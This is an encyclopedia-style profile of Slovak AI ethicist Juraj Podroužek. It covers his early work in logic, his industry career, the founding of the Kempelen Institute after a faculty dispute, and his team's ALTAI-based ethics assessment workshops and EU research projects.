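# Juraj Podroužek and AI ethics at the Kempelen Institute in Slovakia

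## Who is Juraj Podroužek, and what did he do before he joined KInIT?

Juraj Podroužek is a Slovak philosopher who works on the ethics of artificial intelligence. He is a senior researcher at the Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies (KInIT), an independent, non-profit research institute in Bratislava, and heads its Ethics and Human Values in Technology team. According to his current KInIT profile, *Juraj Podroužek*, he studies how to translate ethical principles into concrete practice and how to build the "moral sensitivity" of people who make AI systems, which is their ability to notice a moral problem in their own work, see whom it affects and ask what to do about it. From 2020 to 2025 he sat on CERAI, the Slovak government's advisory committee on the ethics and regulation of AI. He started out in logic and the philosophy of language, then spent more than a decade in technology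 companies before turning to AI ethics.

AI ethics is the part of applied ethics that deals with how people ought to build, use and limit AI systems. For example, a bank that uses a program to score loan applicants has to decide whether a rejected applicant deserves an explanation, and what to do if the program turns down one group more often than another. The people who design the system have to decide the questions that the law doesn't settle.

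Podroužek mostly works on "trustworthy AI", the European version of AI ethics. The term comes from an expert group that the European Commission set up in 2018, and it means AI that is lawful, ethical and robust. The group spelled this out in seven broad requirements. People should keep control of an AI system, and the system should work reliably and safely, protect personal data, be transparent, treat different groups fairly, and do no harm to society or the environment. Someone should also be accountable for what it does. In *Data ethicist Juraj Podroužek*, an interview with the Slovak biometrics company Innovatrics, he explained that transparency means people should know that they are entering a space where AI is in use, and should be able to understand how the system reached its conclusion. He added that the second is not always easy with deep learning.

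### Comenius University and the Academy of Sciences

Podroužek studied at Comenius University in Bratislava, which gave him its Rector's award in 2006 for his master's thesis. He then earned a PhD in philosophy, but published accounts differ on where. *Juraj Podroužek* (2021), the biography on KInIT's Slovak site, places the PhD at Comenius and only his research in semantics and analytic philosophy at the Slovak Academy of Sciences. Innovatrics, in the introduction to its interview, places the PhD at the Academy. Neither account gives the year of the PhD or the title of its thesis.

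Both could be right in a way. The Academy's Institute of Philosophy now offers a doctoral programme in systematic philosophy jointly with Comenius, according to its call for applicants, Filozofický ústav SAV's *Doktorandské štúdium filozofie* (2026). This kind of arrangement lets a student do the research at the Academy and still hold a Comenius degree. We can only guess whether it already covered Podroužek in the 2000s, so the conflict remains unresolved. KInIT's version is probably more reliable, since KInIT is his employer.

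Podroužek worked at the Academy, a public research body where a post is a research job rather than a government office. ITAPA's *Juraj Podroužek*, a speaker biography from a Slovak conference on digital technology, also lists him at the Institute of Philosophy.

In 2010 he received the appreciation award of the President of the Slovak Republic for young scientists. The Slovak Academy of Sciences' *Ceny prezidenta SR mladým vedcom* (2011) describes the next year's awards, when President Ivan Gašparovič gave glass owls to thirteen of the Academy's researchers, none older than 33. Their fields ranged from theoretical physics to folk music, and three were still doctoral students. Gašparovič was presenting the awards for only the second time, so if Podroužek's belongs to the same series, it came from the first round and he was at the Academy in 2010.

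### Logic, meaning and Moore's paradox

His philosophical work from these years is easiest to trace through the CV of Igor Sedlár, a logician who earned his master's degree at Comenius in 2006 and his doctorate there in 2009. The CV lists five papers and six talks that he and Podroužek wrote or gave together (Sedlár, 2017). The talks took place between September 2008 and June 2010.

Three of the papers concern what the two called the logic of simple processes. One of these, "A New Notion of Meaning Connection and the Logic of Simple Processes" (2010), is a twelve-page contribution to *The Logica Yearbook*, the volume of an annual logic conference in the Czech town of Hejnice. The phrase "meaning connection" relates to an old objection to how classical logic treats the word "if". In classical logic, a conditional is true whenever its first part is false or its second part is true. "If Bratislava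 lies on the Atlantic, then seven is a prime number" is therefore true, although its two halves are unrelated. Many logicians have wanted a stricter "if" that requires some link in meaning between the halves, but they disagree about what the link should be. Sedlár had published a paper of his own on three kinds of meaning connection in 2009.

In another joint paper, for a 2010 workshop in San Sebastián, the two examined the relation between justification logic and dynamic epistemic logic, both newer systems. The first tracks the reasons behind each belief, and the second models how knowledge changes when new information arrives.

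The fifth paper, "Logics of Moore's Paradox", came out in 2011 and runs to eighteen pages in the next *Logica Yearbook*, according to the bibliography in Philosophie.ch's *Juraj Podroužek*. The English philosopher G. E. Moore drew attention to sentences such as "It is raining, but I do not believe that it is raining". The sentence is not a contradiction. If Eva is sitting in a windowless room, it may be raining while she does not believe it is, and anyone else could truthfully report both facts. Yet Eva cannot sincerely assert the sentence herself, or even believe it, without absurdity. Philosophers have argued since Moore about what exactly is wrong with such sentences.

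Belief logic, also called doxastic logic, offers an answer. Write *p* for "it is raining" and B*p* for "Eva believes that *p*"; the sign ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". Now assume three things about Eva as a rational believer. If she believes an "and" statement, she believes both halves. She never believes a statement together with its negation. And whenever she believes something, she also believes that she believes it. The argument, as set out by Rieger (2015), in *Moore’s Paradox, Introspection and Doxastic Logic*, then takes three steps:

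1. Suppose Eva believes the sentence: B(*p* ∧ ¬B*p*). Then she believes each half, so B*p* and B¬B*p*.
2. Since she believes *p*, she believes that she believes it: BB*p*.
3. She now believes B*p* and also believes ¬B*p*, which the second assumption forbids.

Step 2 is doubtful. Rieger objects that someone who fails to notice her own beliefs seems to have something more like bad eyesight than a defect of reason. But the argument works without step 2. By step 1 alone, Eva believes that it is raining, which the second half of the sentence denies. So if she believes the sentence, it is false, whether or not it is raining.

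Rieger therefore replaces the assumption about introspection with a weaker rule: anyone who believes that she does not believe something really does not believe it. Applied to step 1, the rule turns B¬B*p* into ¬B*p*, which contradicts B*p*. He proves that adding this rule to basic belief logic is exactly strong enough to exclude every belief that is consistent in itself but cannot be true once someone holds it. The rule also excludes belief in the paradox's other form, "It is raining and I believe that it is not raining".

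This analysis is Rieger's own and appeared four years after Podroužek and Sedlár's paper, but it helps put their work in context. Rieger remarks that few people had treated the paradox formally since the logician Jaakko Hintikka's pioneering work of 1962. Podroužek and Sedlár also spoke on absurd beliefs at a workshop on Wittgenstein in Pilsen in November 2009, on the scope of the paradox in Tilburg the following February, and on its logics at Hejnice in June 2010. Sedlár then continued alone, and in *Moorean Sentences in Update Semantics* (2011) he proposed a solution within a theory that treats the meaning of a sentence as the change it makes to a body of information.

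Podroužek also reviewed *Jména a deskripce* ("Names and Descriptions"), a book by the Czech logician Jiří Raclavský. The Slovak National Library's catalogue lists the review as related to Zouhar's *Význam a jazyková prax*, an article on meaning and linguistic practice. Names and descriptions are a standard topic in semantics. The name "Aristotle" and the description "the teacher of Alexander the Great" refer to the same man, but Aristotle would still have been Aristotle if he had never taught Alexander. Philosophers of language disagree about whether a name nevertheless gets its meaning from such descriptions.

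### A decade in technology companies

Podroužek then left research. He told Innovatrics that he had gone into the corporate world more than ten years earlier and had worked mostly for technology companies. He was an analyst and project manager at IT companies, and later led a team as vice-president of customer success at a start-up that used AI to analyse what happens inside shops. Someone with that title usually makes sure that clients get what they need from a product after they have bought it. He also designed computer games at some point.

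None of his biographies names an employer or dates a job. KInIT's biography, posted in February 2021, says he spent over a decade in industry before returning to research, so he must have moved to industry around 2010, the year of the President's award and his last joint talk with Sedlár. The two careers may have overlapped.

The start-up job matters most for his later work. In-store analytics software observes people who came to shop, and someone in charge of clients sees what those clients want to do with the results. This connection is an inference, since Podroužek has not singled out this employer and his own explanation is more general.

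### The turn to ethics

He told Innovatrics that the trigger was the moral dilemmas he kept running into at technology firms, which intuition alone could not solve. He had seen how much the work affected society, and that the same technology could make people's lives easier or harm them. He also came to reject engineers' common defence that a technology is like a knife, good or bad depending only on the user. In his view, the people who design a technology put their values into it, whether they think about this or not. Companies already do so deliberately with security and accessibility, by following standards and established design methods, and he saw no reason to treat privacy or human dignity differently.

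He dated this change to "the past six years". The interview is undated, but the AI Act, the European Union's law on AI, was still a proposal when he gave it, so it took place between 2021 and 2024. His interest in digital ethics therefore began sometime between 2015 and 2018, while he was still in industry.

The earliest dated record of Podroužek's work on technology ethics is a university course, "Ethics of information technologies". KInIT lists it among the courses he has taught and refers readers to the 2019/2020 catalogue of the Faculty of Informatics and Information Technologies at the Slovak University of Technology (Slovenská technická univerzita v Bratislave, *Katalóg predmetov*, 2019). If he taught the course that year, he was lecturing on ethics to future programmers by about the time KInIT was founded in 2020, and he may have started earlier.

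Outside the university, he co-founded E-tika, which examines the ethical and social effects of information and communication technology. Innovatrics calls it an informal group, while ITAPA calls it an association. Its best-known product is a Slovak-language podcast that Podroužek hosted with Miroslav Pikus, an IT consultant and publicist. The first-season credits on KInIT's *E-tika* list him as "IT manager and philosopher", which fairly describes his position between two careers. Nástupište 1-12, a multimedia centre for contemporary culture, produced the series with E-tika, using money from a public arts fund.

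That first season was a summer series of eight episodes. The first episode was about why anyone should address ethics in IT. Later episodes covered privacy, irresponsible innovation, smart cities and the problems digital technology cannot solve there, whether a hacker can be ethical, and virtual reality. Mária Bieliková, the computer scientist who heads KInIT, was the guest for the episode on artificial intelligence. The season's page went up in May 2021 together with the first episode of the second season, so the summer series dates from 2020 or earlier.

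The hosts said they worried that people sometimes release a technology and only then discover what it does to society, when it may be too late to change it. Podroužek made the same point to Innovatrics as a lesson from business. He said that preaching about a company that has already invaded people's privacy achieves little, and that it is better to identify the risks beforehand and design around them.

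KInIT helped to make the second season, which ran from May to December 2021. KInIT's *E-tika podcast* (2022) lists episodes on disinformation bubbles, biased AI, transhumanism, the regulation of digital technologies, data, parenthood and biometrics. It also introduces the Christmas special that closed the series, in which the hosts had no guest and talked about how two seasons of interviews had changed their idea of ethics in technology.

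## How did KInIT come to have an ethics team, and who built it with him?

KInIT, where Podroužek returned to research, grew out of a dispute at the informatics faculty of the Slovak University of Technology, where he had taught his course on IT ethics. The dispute left a group of experienced computer scientists free to start something new in the summer of 2020. The main news reports on the dispute don't mention Podroužek.

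### The dispute at the informatics faculty

Mária Bieliková helped found the faculty and was its dean until Ivan Kotuliak took over in December 2019. On 9 January 2020 Kotuliak dismissed her from her professorship with immediate effect. He cited anonymous reports about suspected tax problems during her time as dean, according to Hajčáková's *Former dean who was fired* (2020).

The suspicions concerned students who worked on the faculty's commercial contracts. The faculty had paid them through scholarships and withheld no tax. In FIIT STU's June press release *Kvestor STU na včerajšom zasadnutí Správnej rady STU potvrdil potrebu podať opravné* (2020), Kotuliak said that the faculty's leadership had probably erred in 2016–2018 and that the practice bordered on illegal employment. The faculty expected to pay tens of thousands of euros in back taxes and penalties.

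Bieliková rejected this in a statement to Slovak public radio, printed with a report by McCormick, in *A faculty in crisis at the Slovak University of Technology*. She said that every audit had been positive, that the practice was older than her deanship, and that other universities did the same. She also said that the university's bursar had never confirmed any mistake and had treated the corrected tax returns as a precaution. In the faculty's own press release, the bursar partly supported her by speaking of the need for "procedural caution", but he also called the practice a shortcoming that had already been corrected for 2019.

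After the dismissal, more than 1,500 people signed a petition supporting Bieliková within a day. On 14 January she and Kotuliak met the rector and two other senior university figures. According to the faculty's press statement, *Tlačové vyhlásenie* (2020), Kotuliak agreed to cancel the dismissal to reduce tension, while the university's controller continued to examine the complaint. But Bieliková decided not to return. She told Hajčáková that the last straw was the faculty senate election of 16 January, which the election commission declared invalid. In her radio statement she added that Kotuliak had said in the media that he would fire her again, and that he had refused to include a guarantee of an independent investigation in her new contract. She had also turned down an AI post at the rector's office because she would have had to give up her tenured professorship.

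By the end of January, 31 employees were demanding Kotuliak's resignation and threatening to strike, according to The Slovak Spectator's *A heated situation at one of STU faculties* (2020). In June the faculty lost 26 academics. McCormick writes that it dismissed eight and that 18 resigned in protest, and puts the loss at two-thirds of the academic staff. Dragu, in *FIIT STU Dean survives no-confidence motion*, gives two-thirds as the share of professors and senior lecturers only. The rector wanted Kotuliak out, but the university senate's vote in July fell short, with 18 for removal, 13 against and three abstaining, according to Dragu's *STU's IT faculty dean keeps his post*. Kotuliak's current term as dean runs until 2027.

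The courts have not settled whether the dismissal was lawful. The Slovak Supreme Court set out the history in a ruling of 26 February 2026 (Najvyšší súd SR, 2026). The published text omits the plaintiff's name, but the faculty, her office and the date of the dismissal match. In 2023 a district court found the dismissal invalid and awarded her three years of back pay. It held that the notice described no specific misconduct, that a dean was entitled to sign the contracts in question, and that the first two dated from before she became dean. In 2024 an appeal court rejected her claim without considering these points, because she had sued the faculty rather than the university, which it considered her employer. The Supreme Court overturned that judgment and told the appeal court to decide again in light of newer case law. That case law also leans towards treating the university as the employer,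 so the new hearing may not help her.

### An institute funded by companies

In early July 2020, after a late-night call, Bieliková and a former colleague living in the United States wrote a one-page outline of an independent research institute. In KInIT's *Meet Mária Bieliková* (2025), an interview for the institute's fifth anniversary, she said that public funding had been out of the question. Five Slovak companies paid for the start instead: the security software firm ESET, Tatra banka, Innovatrics, the communications agency Seesame and the software company Softec. ESET's chief executive, Richard Marko, said in KInIT's *Members & donors* that the shortage of experts in Slovakia hurt his company and that it wanted to reverse the brain drain.

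The founders announced KInIT in August and named it after Wolfgang von Kempelen, the eighteenth-century Bratislava inventor who built a speaking machine and a famous chess-playing "automaton". They then had to hire 24 people within three days. On 5 November, about a month after starting work, they applied for their first European grant, which they won.

KInIT calls itself independent. It is separate from the universities and the state, but less so from industry. Of the seven trustees it names, four are executives of ESET, Tatra banka, Innovatrics and Softec. Innovatrics sells face recognition, one of the most disputed uses of AI, so its link to the institute is especially relevant to the ethics team's opinions on biometrics. There is no sign that the companies have interfered with the team's work, but they did help pay for the institute. KInIT has become less dependent on them, and Bieliková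 said in 2025 that nearly two-thirds of its funding now came from other sources.

### Why the institute wanted philosophers

Bieliková says Podroužek joined "already in the preparatory phase", which puts his arrival between July and early autumn 2020, though neither of them gives a date.

In his anniversary interview, KInIT's *Meet Juraj Podroužek*, he said the founders thought about ethics from the beginning. They wanted the institute to consider the social effects of its own research and of the systems it would help companies build. They soon decided that this needed a separate team, with people mainly from the humanities and social sciences. At first he and Bieliková handled the topic largely by themselves while they looked for someone who could take on regulation.

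The team was meant to be a working part of the groups that develop AI, not "philosophers sitting in the corner criticising everyone else", as Podroužek put it. This fits his view that developers should look for risks before they release a product. But philosophers and lawyers who work this way have to learn enough about each system to follow the computer scientists, and explain their own concerns without jargon. He said finding this common language is still one of his team's biggest challenges.

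Bieliková tells the same story from the engineering side. She recalled endless arguments at the university about how much of the humanities belonged in a technical education, and said she had known from the start that KInIT must connect the two. The institute published both recollections, so they could make the plan sound tidier than it was. They get some support from KInIT's team page, which lists an ethics consultant, Tomáš Gál, who started in December 2020, only months after the launch.

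### The people

Bieliková, Podroužek's closest ally at KInIT, made the team part of the institute, which she still runs as director general. She became known for her research on web personalisation, which adapts websites to each user, and she has written with Podroužek. She also knew the European approach first-hand as a member of the European Commission's expert group on AI, which produced the seven requirements for trustworthy AI. She chairs CERAI.

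Matúš Mesarčík, who brought legal expertise to the team, joined "after some time", in Podroužek's words, and now leads the institute's work on regulation. Podroužek credits people like him with making it possible to add a legal side to what had been an ethics project. A lawyer can tell a company whether the AI Act allows its product and what paperwork it must keep, but the company may still want ethical advice on whether to build a lawful product that its users would resent. Sára Soľárová specialises in both ethics and law.

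Adrián Gavorník and Katarína Marcinčinová are ethics specialists. Gavorník's part is easier to trace because he is on the staff lists of several projects described below, while Marcinčinová is on none of them.

Daniela Vacek, a researcher on the team, is a philosopher who also works at the Slovak Academy of Sciences' Institute of Philosophy, where Podroužek once worked. She studies responsibility for what AI systems do. In December 2025 the Academy's journal interviewed her about self-driving cars, chatbots that people treat as therapists or partners, and avatars that stand in for real people, according to the Institute of Philosophy's *Who will take responsibility for AI errors?*. If a manager sends an avatar to a meeting and it agrees to a deal she would have refused, someone has to answer for the deal, even though she didn't make the decision and the company that built the avatar didn't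 know about the meeting.

The team has ten members, including a doctoral student, an intern and two volunteers. The institute's staff list has more than a hundred names.

### The European projects

KInIT's profile of Podroužek lists four projects under Horizon Europe, the European Union's main research funding programme. His team's share in them varies a lot.

ALFIE is the project closest to his own research. It runs from October 2024 to September 2027 and has ten partners in six countries, including Bosch and four universities. KInIT's *ALFIE* describes a forum where citizens, officials, lawyers and AI professionals discuss the ethics and law of AI, and a platform for automated machine learning, software that chooses and trains a model by itself. For example, a clinic manager who wants to predict missed appointments could describe the task in ordinary language, and the platform would build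 the model and explain it to her.

The ethics team examines whether the existing principles for trustworthy AI work in real applications and how to improve them. At the project's first meeting, described in KInIT's *ALFIE’s Kick-Off Meeting held in Nicosia*, Podroužek set out two questions: which ethics frameworks and tools stakeholders know and how well these cover the requirements of trustworthy AI, and which dimensions of moral sensitivity the frameworks take into account. The second question is more unusual. A framework can list every relevant principle without helping a programmer notice that one of them applies to her own project. A clinic manager has even less protection, since she may never work with a programmer.

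A related project, SensAI, takes this further. According to KInIT's *SensAI*, its researchers want to identify measurable components of moral sensitivity so that they can track over a long period whether people who build AI recognise and deal with ethical dilemmas. This would be valuable if it works, because ethics workshops are easy to run but their effects are hard to prove. It is also difficult, because people who know their moral awareness is being tested will probably look harder for moral problems than they do on an ordinary working day. SensAI also covers assessing AI's impact on fundamental rights and improving language models for Slovak.

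EUDHIT, the European Digital Humanism Initiative, spreads ideas more than it tests them. Digital humanism is the view that people should shape digital technology to serve human values, rights and democracy. *Promoting digital humanism principles for an inclusive society*, the project's entry in the EU's research database CORDIS, classes it as a "coordination and support action", a type of grant for networks, training and standards. According to KInIT's *EUDHIT*, the institute runs training and symposia, and organises meetings for start-ups and smaller companies that want to build trustworthy products. Podroužek, Mesarčík, Soľárová and Gavorník all work on the project.

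His team had a much smaller role in AI4Europe. The project ran from July 2022 to the end of 2025 and brought together 24 institutions from 15 countries to improve a shared online platform where AI researchers can find and reuse models, code and other resources. KInIT worked on tools for responsible AI and for repeating other people's experiments, and the engineer Martin Tamajka led the technical part. Podroužek is the only current ethics team member on the staff list in KInIT's *AI4Europe*.

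The largest of the four is lorAI, which runs from March 2025 to February 2031 and should turn KInIT into a European centre for "low-resource" AI, meaning AI built where data or computing power is scarce. Slovak is an example, since language models have far less text to learn from in Slovak than in English. The project brings Slovakia €10.9 million from the EU over six years, plus co-financing from the Slovak education ministry, according to KInIT's *lorAI*. KInIT now receives a good deal of public money, which it had no chance of getting in 2020.

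Podroužek and Mesarčík are among the 28 KInIT people assigned to lorAI. The institute says the project emphasises the ethical use of technology but describes no separate task for the ethics team, so Podroužek's involvement alone doesn't make lorAI an ethics project. Bieliková said in 2025 that the team had recently won two European projects whose main theme was social science and the humanities. She didn't name them, but ALFIE and EUDHIT fit her description best.

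### Teaching and publications

Outside these projects, Podroužek taught "Ethics and Law in Trustworthy AI: Foundations and Applications" in 2025 at ESSAI, the European summer school on artificial intelligence. The title reflects the combination of ethics and law that his team had developed since Mesarčík joined. His other courses include an online one on trustworthy AI in practice for AIDA, an academy for doctoral students in AI, and one on the ethics and regulation of AI for the MiniTechMBA programme. He has also chaired the trustworthy AI committee of the AI Awards since 2024.

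No paper of his dated 2025 or 2026 is easy to find, and KInIT's project descriptions set out aims and tasks rather than findings. ALFIE has most of a year left, so answers to the two questions he posed in Nicosia may still appear.

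## How does his team assess the ethics of an AI system?

Podroužek calls ethics assessments the flagship of his team's work. In workshops with the team, the developers of an AI system check it against ethical principles and decide what to change. The team takes these principles from ALTAI, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI that the European Commission's expert group wrote. The team has added three tools of its own because it found that the list alone gives developers too little to act on.

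### The questionnaire

The expert group presented ALTAI on 17 July 2020, after a trial of an earlier version by over 350 participants, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment* (2020). ALTAI has more than a hundred questions, grouped under the seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, the website that hosts the questionnaire, divides each requirement into parts. For example, technical robustness includes a fallback plan and reproducible results, and accountability includes audits and redress.

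*Utilising the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (Gavornik, Podroužek and colleagues, 2022) sets out the team's method. They kept the Assessment List (ALTAI) as the core because it is well known in Europe and its requirements largely match those in other guidelines. But they knew of no established procedure for putting it into practice. A company that answers its questions gets recommendations such as "Establish mechanisms to ensure fairness in your AI system", which few developers would know how to implement.

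### What the team added

The team begins by mapping stakeholders. ALTAI mostly distinguishes between end users, other people affected by the system's decisions, and society, but Gavornik and colleagues wanted finer groups. Direct stakeholders design, use or manage the system. Indirect stakeholders do none of these things, but the system can still affect them considerably, often later on. The team places each group on a chart according to how much benefit or harm it can expect and its awareness of or sensitivity to these effects.

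Their sample chart is for a sentiment analysis tool, software that judges the tone of a text. A social network might use one to moderate posts. If the tool rated a harmless joke as hostile, the person who posted it could lose their account without learning that software had read the joke. This person would be in the group with much to lose and little awareness of the tool, which a company can easily overlook. The chart also helps the company plan what to tell each group and see whom its countermeasures will affect.

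The team next maps how data moves through the system, using a template from the Open Data Institute. It does this because developers often answered ALTAI questions, such as whether the company has considered the privacy implications of its data, without finding any specific problem. The team also notes whether each data source is reliable, appropriate and fair to use. These judgements can change over time. People may have accepted a few years ago that companies collected their public posts from the internet, but object to it now.

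Finally, the team turns the answers to ALTAI's questions into a matrix of risks. For each risk it records whom the risk affects most, how likely and how severe it is, what kind of action the company can take, and a countermeasure. The 2022 paper gives three examples from an assessment of a facial recognition system:

| Risk | Most affected | Likelihood (1–5) | Impact (1–5) | Action | Countermeasure |
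|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced recognition: people have to accept biometric identification, without exceptions | People the camera captures, whether or not they know about it | 5 | 4 | Influence | Best-practice guidelines for the companies that install the system, such as a separate entrance for conventional access |
| Lack of awareness: people don't know why the place uses facial recognition | People the camera captures; society | 4 | 4 | Act | Inform people before they enter, and explain what to expect before they opt in |
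| Over-reliance: people trust the machine and stop using their own judgement | Operators; companies that install the system | 4 | 3 | Influence | Courses for operators and partners on difficult cases; guidelines on accuracy in specific uses |

These countermeasures are much more useful than ALTAI's general advice, because anyone can check whether a building has a second entrance. But the software's maker can't remove the risk of forced recognition, which has the highest scores, by itself. It can't build a second entrance in someone else's stadium and can only advise the company that installs the cameras. The terms "influence" and "act" aren't defined, but their meaning seems clear from the examples.

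The paper also doesn't explain what separates a 4 from a 5, or who decides. The scores are probably the shared judgement of the people taking part, so they would depend on who is there.

### In the workshops

Podroužek said in his anniversary interview with KInIT that the workshops include developers, people responsible for sales or for contact with users, and sometimes the company's leadership. He values the mix because people in different roles can confront each other about what matters to them.

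People outside the company are harder to involve. Gavornik and colleagues admit they have not yet found a good way to include the most affected stakeholders directly. If shoppers whose faces the camera captures don't take part, the developers and the team can only imagine how the system affects them.

Podroužek's team relies on a list of over a hundred questions, which it uses to start a discussion with the company. The team presents a topic, explains why it matters, shows with examples how it might apply to the company's system, and asks the participants to build the arguments themselves. Podroužek objects to checklists when a company fills in a form and the ethicists then tell it what it did right or wrong, so his team tries to avoid using the questions that way.

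The early workshops spent much more time on philosophy, with long discussions of concepts such as justice and human dignity. Some groups enjoyed this and others couldn't follow it, so the team learned to judge how much theory each group could use and to explain the rest through real situations. It also added brainstorming exercises and interactive boards. The team now spends more time at the start explaining that the company will get a risk register rather than a code of conduct. The register is a list of ethical and social risks that the company can keep and work through, as it already does with security or business risks.

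Podroužek cares most about making the participants more morally sensitive, and he hopes this will last after his team leaves. If it does, a few workshops could improve products that the team never sees.

### What an assessment can find: the dental study

A study of dental care shows what the method can add to the law. The team used ALTAI and a human rights impact assessment to evaluate a program that analyses dental X-rays. In *Trustworthy AI in dental care beyond Artificial Intelligence Act*, Slosiarová, Mesarčík and colleagues (2023) combined this experience with a literature review, then checked each risk against the draft AI Act.

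The draft dealt fairly well with some risks. Nearly all the images used to train the program came from white patients, so it might work less well for others. The draft required representative data and checks for bias, which should reduce this risk. But the team found that dentists in large, well-equipped clinics had more reason to adopt the program, and more to gain from it, than those working alone. Two patients with the same toothache could therefore get different care. The draft protected the health of individuals but had no rule about fairness across the healthcare system.

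The draft only partly covered over-reliance. It required makers to help human overseers stay aware that they might trust the machine too much, but the team doubts that awareness is enough and wants specific liability rules as well. The team had no evidence on dentists, but it cites a study of doctors reading electrocardiograms, in which correct computer advice made the doctors more accurate and wrong advice made them less so.

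They found larger gaps for patients. Patients should understand the reasons for a treatment they agree to, but even the dentist may not be able to tell how the program reached its result. The draft required makers to inform the dentist but gave the patient no right to an explanation. Patients may also not know that their X-rays train AI models, and a company could assemble and exploit data on the dental health of a whole country or ethnic group. They concluded that complying with the draft and with data protection law would not remove several of these risks. They added that the draft had no rules on the environmental impact of AI, which legislators had only begun to discuss.

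The study covers one program and doesn't estimate how often any of these harms occur. Some of the risks also have little to do with AI. An expensive new X-ray machine would favour large clinics too, and the older dentists who turned the program down were partly tired of new technology. A company that sells to dentists would still want to know about both problems, and a legal check probably wouldn't reveal them.

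### How it fits the law

Gavornik and colleagues designed their method so that a company could reuse the results for its legal duties. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already requires a company to carry out an impact assessment before it processes personal data in a way likely to put people's rights at high risk. The company has to describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks and plan measures against them. It should also ask for the views of the people concerned.

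The data map can supply much of the description, the stakeholder map shows whose views to ask for, and the matrix lists risks and measures. None of the three directly establishes whether the processing is necessary, so a company could fill in a good matrix for a facial recognition system it doesn't need.

The AI Act adds a "conformity assessment", in which the provider shows that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before selling it. In 2022 this was only a proposal. The rules now differ by type of system, as the European Commission's *Article 43* sets out:

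- For most uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, the provider does the assessment internally. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives software that sorts job applications as an example of a high-risk use.
- For biometric systems on that list, such as remote facial recognition, the provider may do it internally only if it has fully applied official European standards or, where they exist, the EU's common specifications. Otherwise it needs a "notified body", an outside organisation with the authority to certify products.
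- For products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the provider follows the existing procedure for that product and includes the AI requirements. The dental program probably belongs here.

This version of the article doesn't yet include amendments that the EU passed in 2026, so details may have changed.

The same amendments postponed the duties. The standards that tell companies how to comply were late, and so were the national arrangements for assessing conformity. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites both delays as reasons compliance had become more burdensome than expected. The rules for the listed uses now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025). When that timeline was last updated, in October 2026, only one standard for high-risk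 systems, on quality management, had come out. If the others aren't ready by December 2027, makers of remote facial recognition may have to go to an outside certifier.

In 2022 the team argued that assessing ethical risks should be a binding part of the conformity assessment, and that ALTAI could play an important role in it. Article 43 of the EU AI Act mentions neither ethics assessment nor ALTAI. A company can use its risk register when preparing the legal paperwork, but the ethics assessment is still voluntary.

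### Does it work?

Nobody seems to have measured whether the team's assessments change the systems or the people who make them. The 2022 paper is based on its authors' experience with "numerous" assessments, and neither it nor the dental study reports how many countermeasures the companies carried out. Podroužek said in the interview that some companies had changed a process after a workshop. One partner told him the workshops were perhaps its most important event of the year because its people could talk among themselves and understand their product better, though a good workshop on almost any subject might have earned the same praise.

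In *Fostering Ethical Sensitivity in AI Practitioners Through Ethics-based Assessment*, Gavornik and Podroužek wrote that the field still lacked empirical evaluations of approaches that cultivate practical wisdom. They offered their own experience, which doesn't fill that gap.

Moral sensitivity, the main goal of the workshops, is even harder to measure than changes to a product. KInIT's *Vyskumna sprava o modelovani moralnej citlivosti tvorcov systemov AI* (2026), a research report on the moral sensitivity of AI makers, explains that it is unclear how the concept relates to similar ones, such as moral competence and practical wisdom. Until researchers know what kind of ability it is, they can't easily decide what to measure or how. The researchers therefore spent the project's second phase on theory and produced a paper that places a broader idea of moral sensitivity within the philosophical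 traditions of virtue and wisdom.

The evidence on ALTAI itself is better, and it supports the team's criticisms. *E-LENS* (2025) cites a review that found ALTAI lacks actionable recommendations for industry. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024) mentions the complaint that ALTAI sets no criterion for passing and leaves companies to assess themselves.

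The most detailed test comes from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF. *Assessment of Trustworthiness of an Industrial AI System using ALTAI*, published by Tokas, Omerovic and Halvorsrud in September 2026, examines a program that recommends products on a Norwegian platform for second-hand goods. The three researchers practised together on one of the seven requirements, then each completed the whole questionnaire alone. Two employees of the platform filled it in together. The four sets of scores differed widely. For transparency, one researcher's score was zero, the other two researchers' scores were moderate, and the company's score was about 4, among the highest it gave itself. All four scores for technical robustness were fairly low.

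ALTAI's advice was again too general. One recommendation was to "take measures to consider" the system's impact on privacy and other rights, the same wording Gavornik and colleagues had complained about four years earlier. Another was to install a stop button, which makes little sense for an online shop. When the researchers asked the company how useful the exercise had been for evaluating the program, it answered "very little useful".

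Tokas and colleagues studied only one system. The platform had bought it ready-made, so even the platform's managers couldn't answer some of the questions, and the questionnaire had no "don't know" option. The researchers can't tell how much of the disagreement came from missing information, vague questions or different values. They still found the process useful for discussion, and recommend that people from different fields work through ALTAI together rather than treat its scores as measurements. Podroužek's team already does something close to this.

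But their result also casts doubt on the team's own scores. If four careful assessments of one program can differ this much, another group might well give forced recognition a 3 instead of a 5. The team usually works with the system's developers, who can answer more of the questions, and this should reduce such differences. The team could check by how much if it had two groups score the same system separately.

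### Teeth and independence

Some critics think that AI ethics achieves little even when people do it well. Rességuier and Rodrigues called it "toothless" in 2020 because it had become trapped in abstract principles. Gavornik and colleagues quote this criticism, take it seriously, and describe two ways a company can abuse an assessment. In "ethics shopping", the company picks only the principles that require the least change. In "bluewashing", it takes superficial measures or makes claims it can't support in order to look ethical.

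They respond by tying each principle to a specific risk and a specific countermeasure in the system's design. They believe this can at least partly prevent both abuses, since a company that has written down "separate entrance" can't easily pretend that a poster about fairness is enough. They also want outside facilitators to explain vague questions and conflicts between requirements. This is a fair answer to the complaint about abstract principles, but the company keeps the register and decides what to do with it, and the team can't force it to act.

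Outside facilitators also need to be independent, which puts KInIT in an awkward position. KInIT's *Seesame* describes the clearest case, a sentiment analysis tool that KInIT's own language researchers had developed with Seesame, one of the five companies that paid for the institute's start. The ethics team then assessed the tool in workshops with researchers from both. One of the dental study's four authors worked for AID, a Bratislava company also known as AI:Dental. A year later, Shebanova, Mesarčík and Slosiarová (2024) wrote *Healthcare Innovation and Artificial Intelligence in European Union* for KInIT and AI:Dental jointly.

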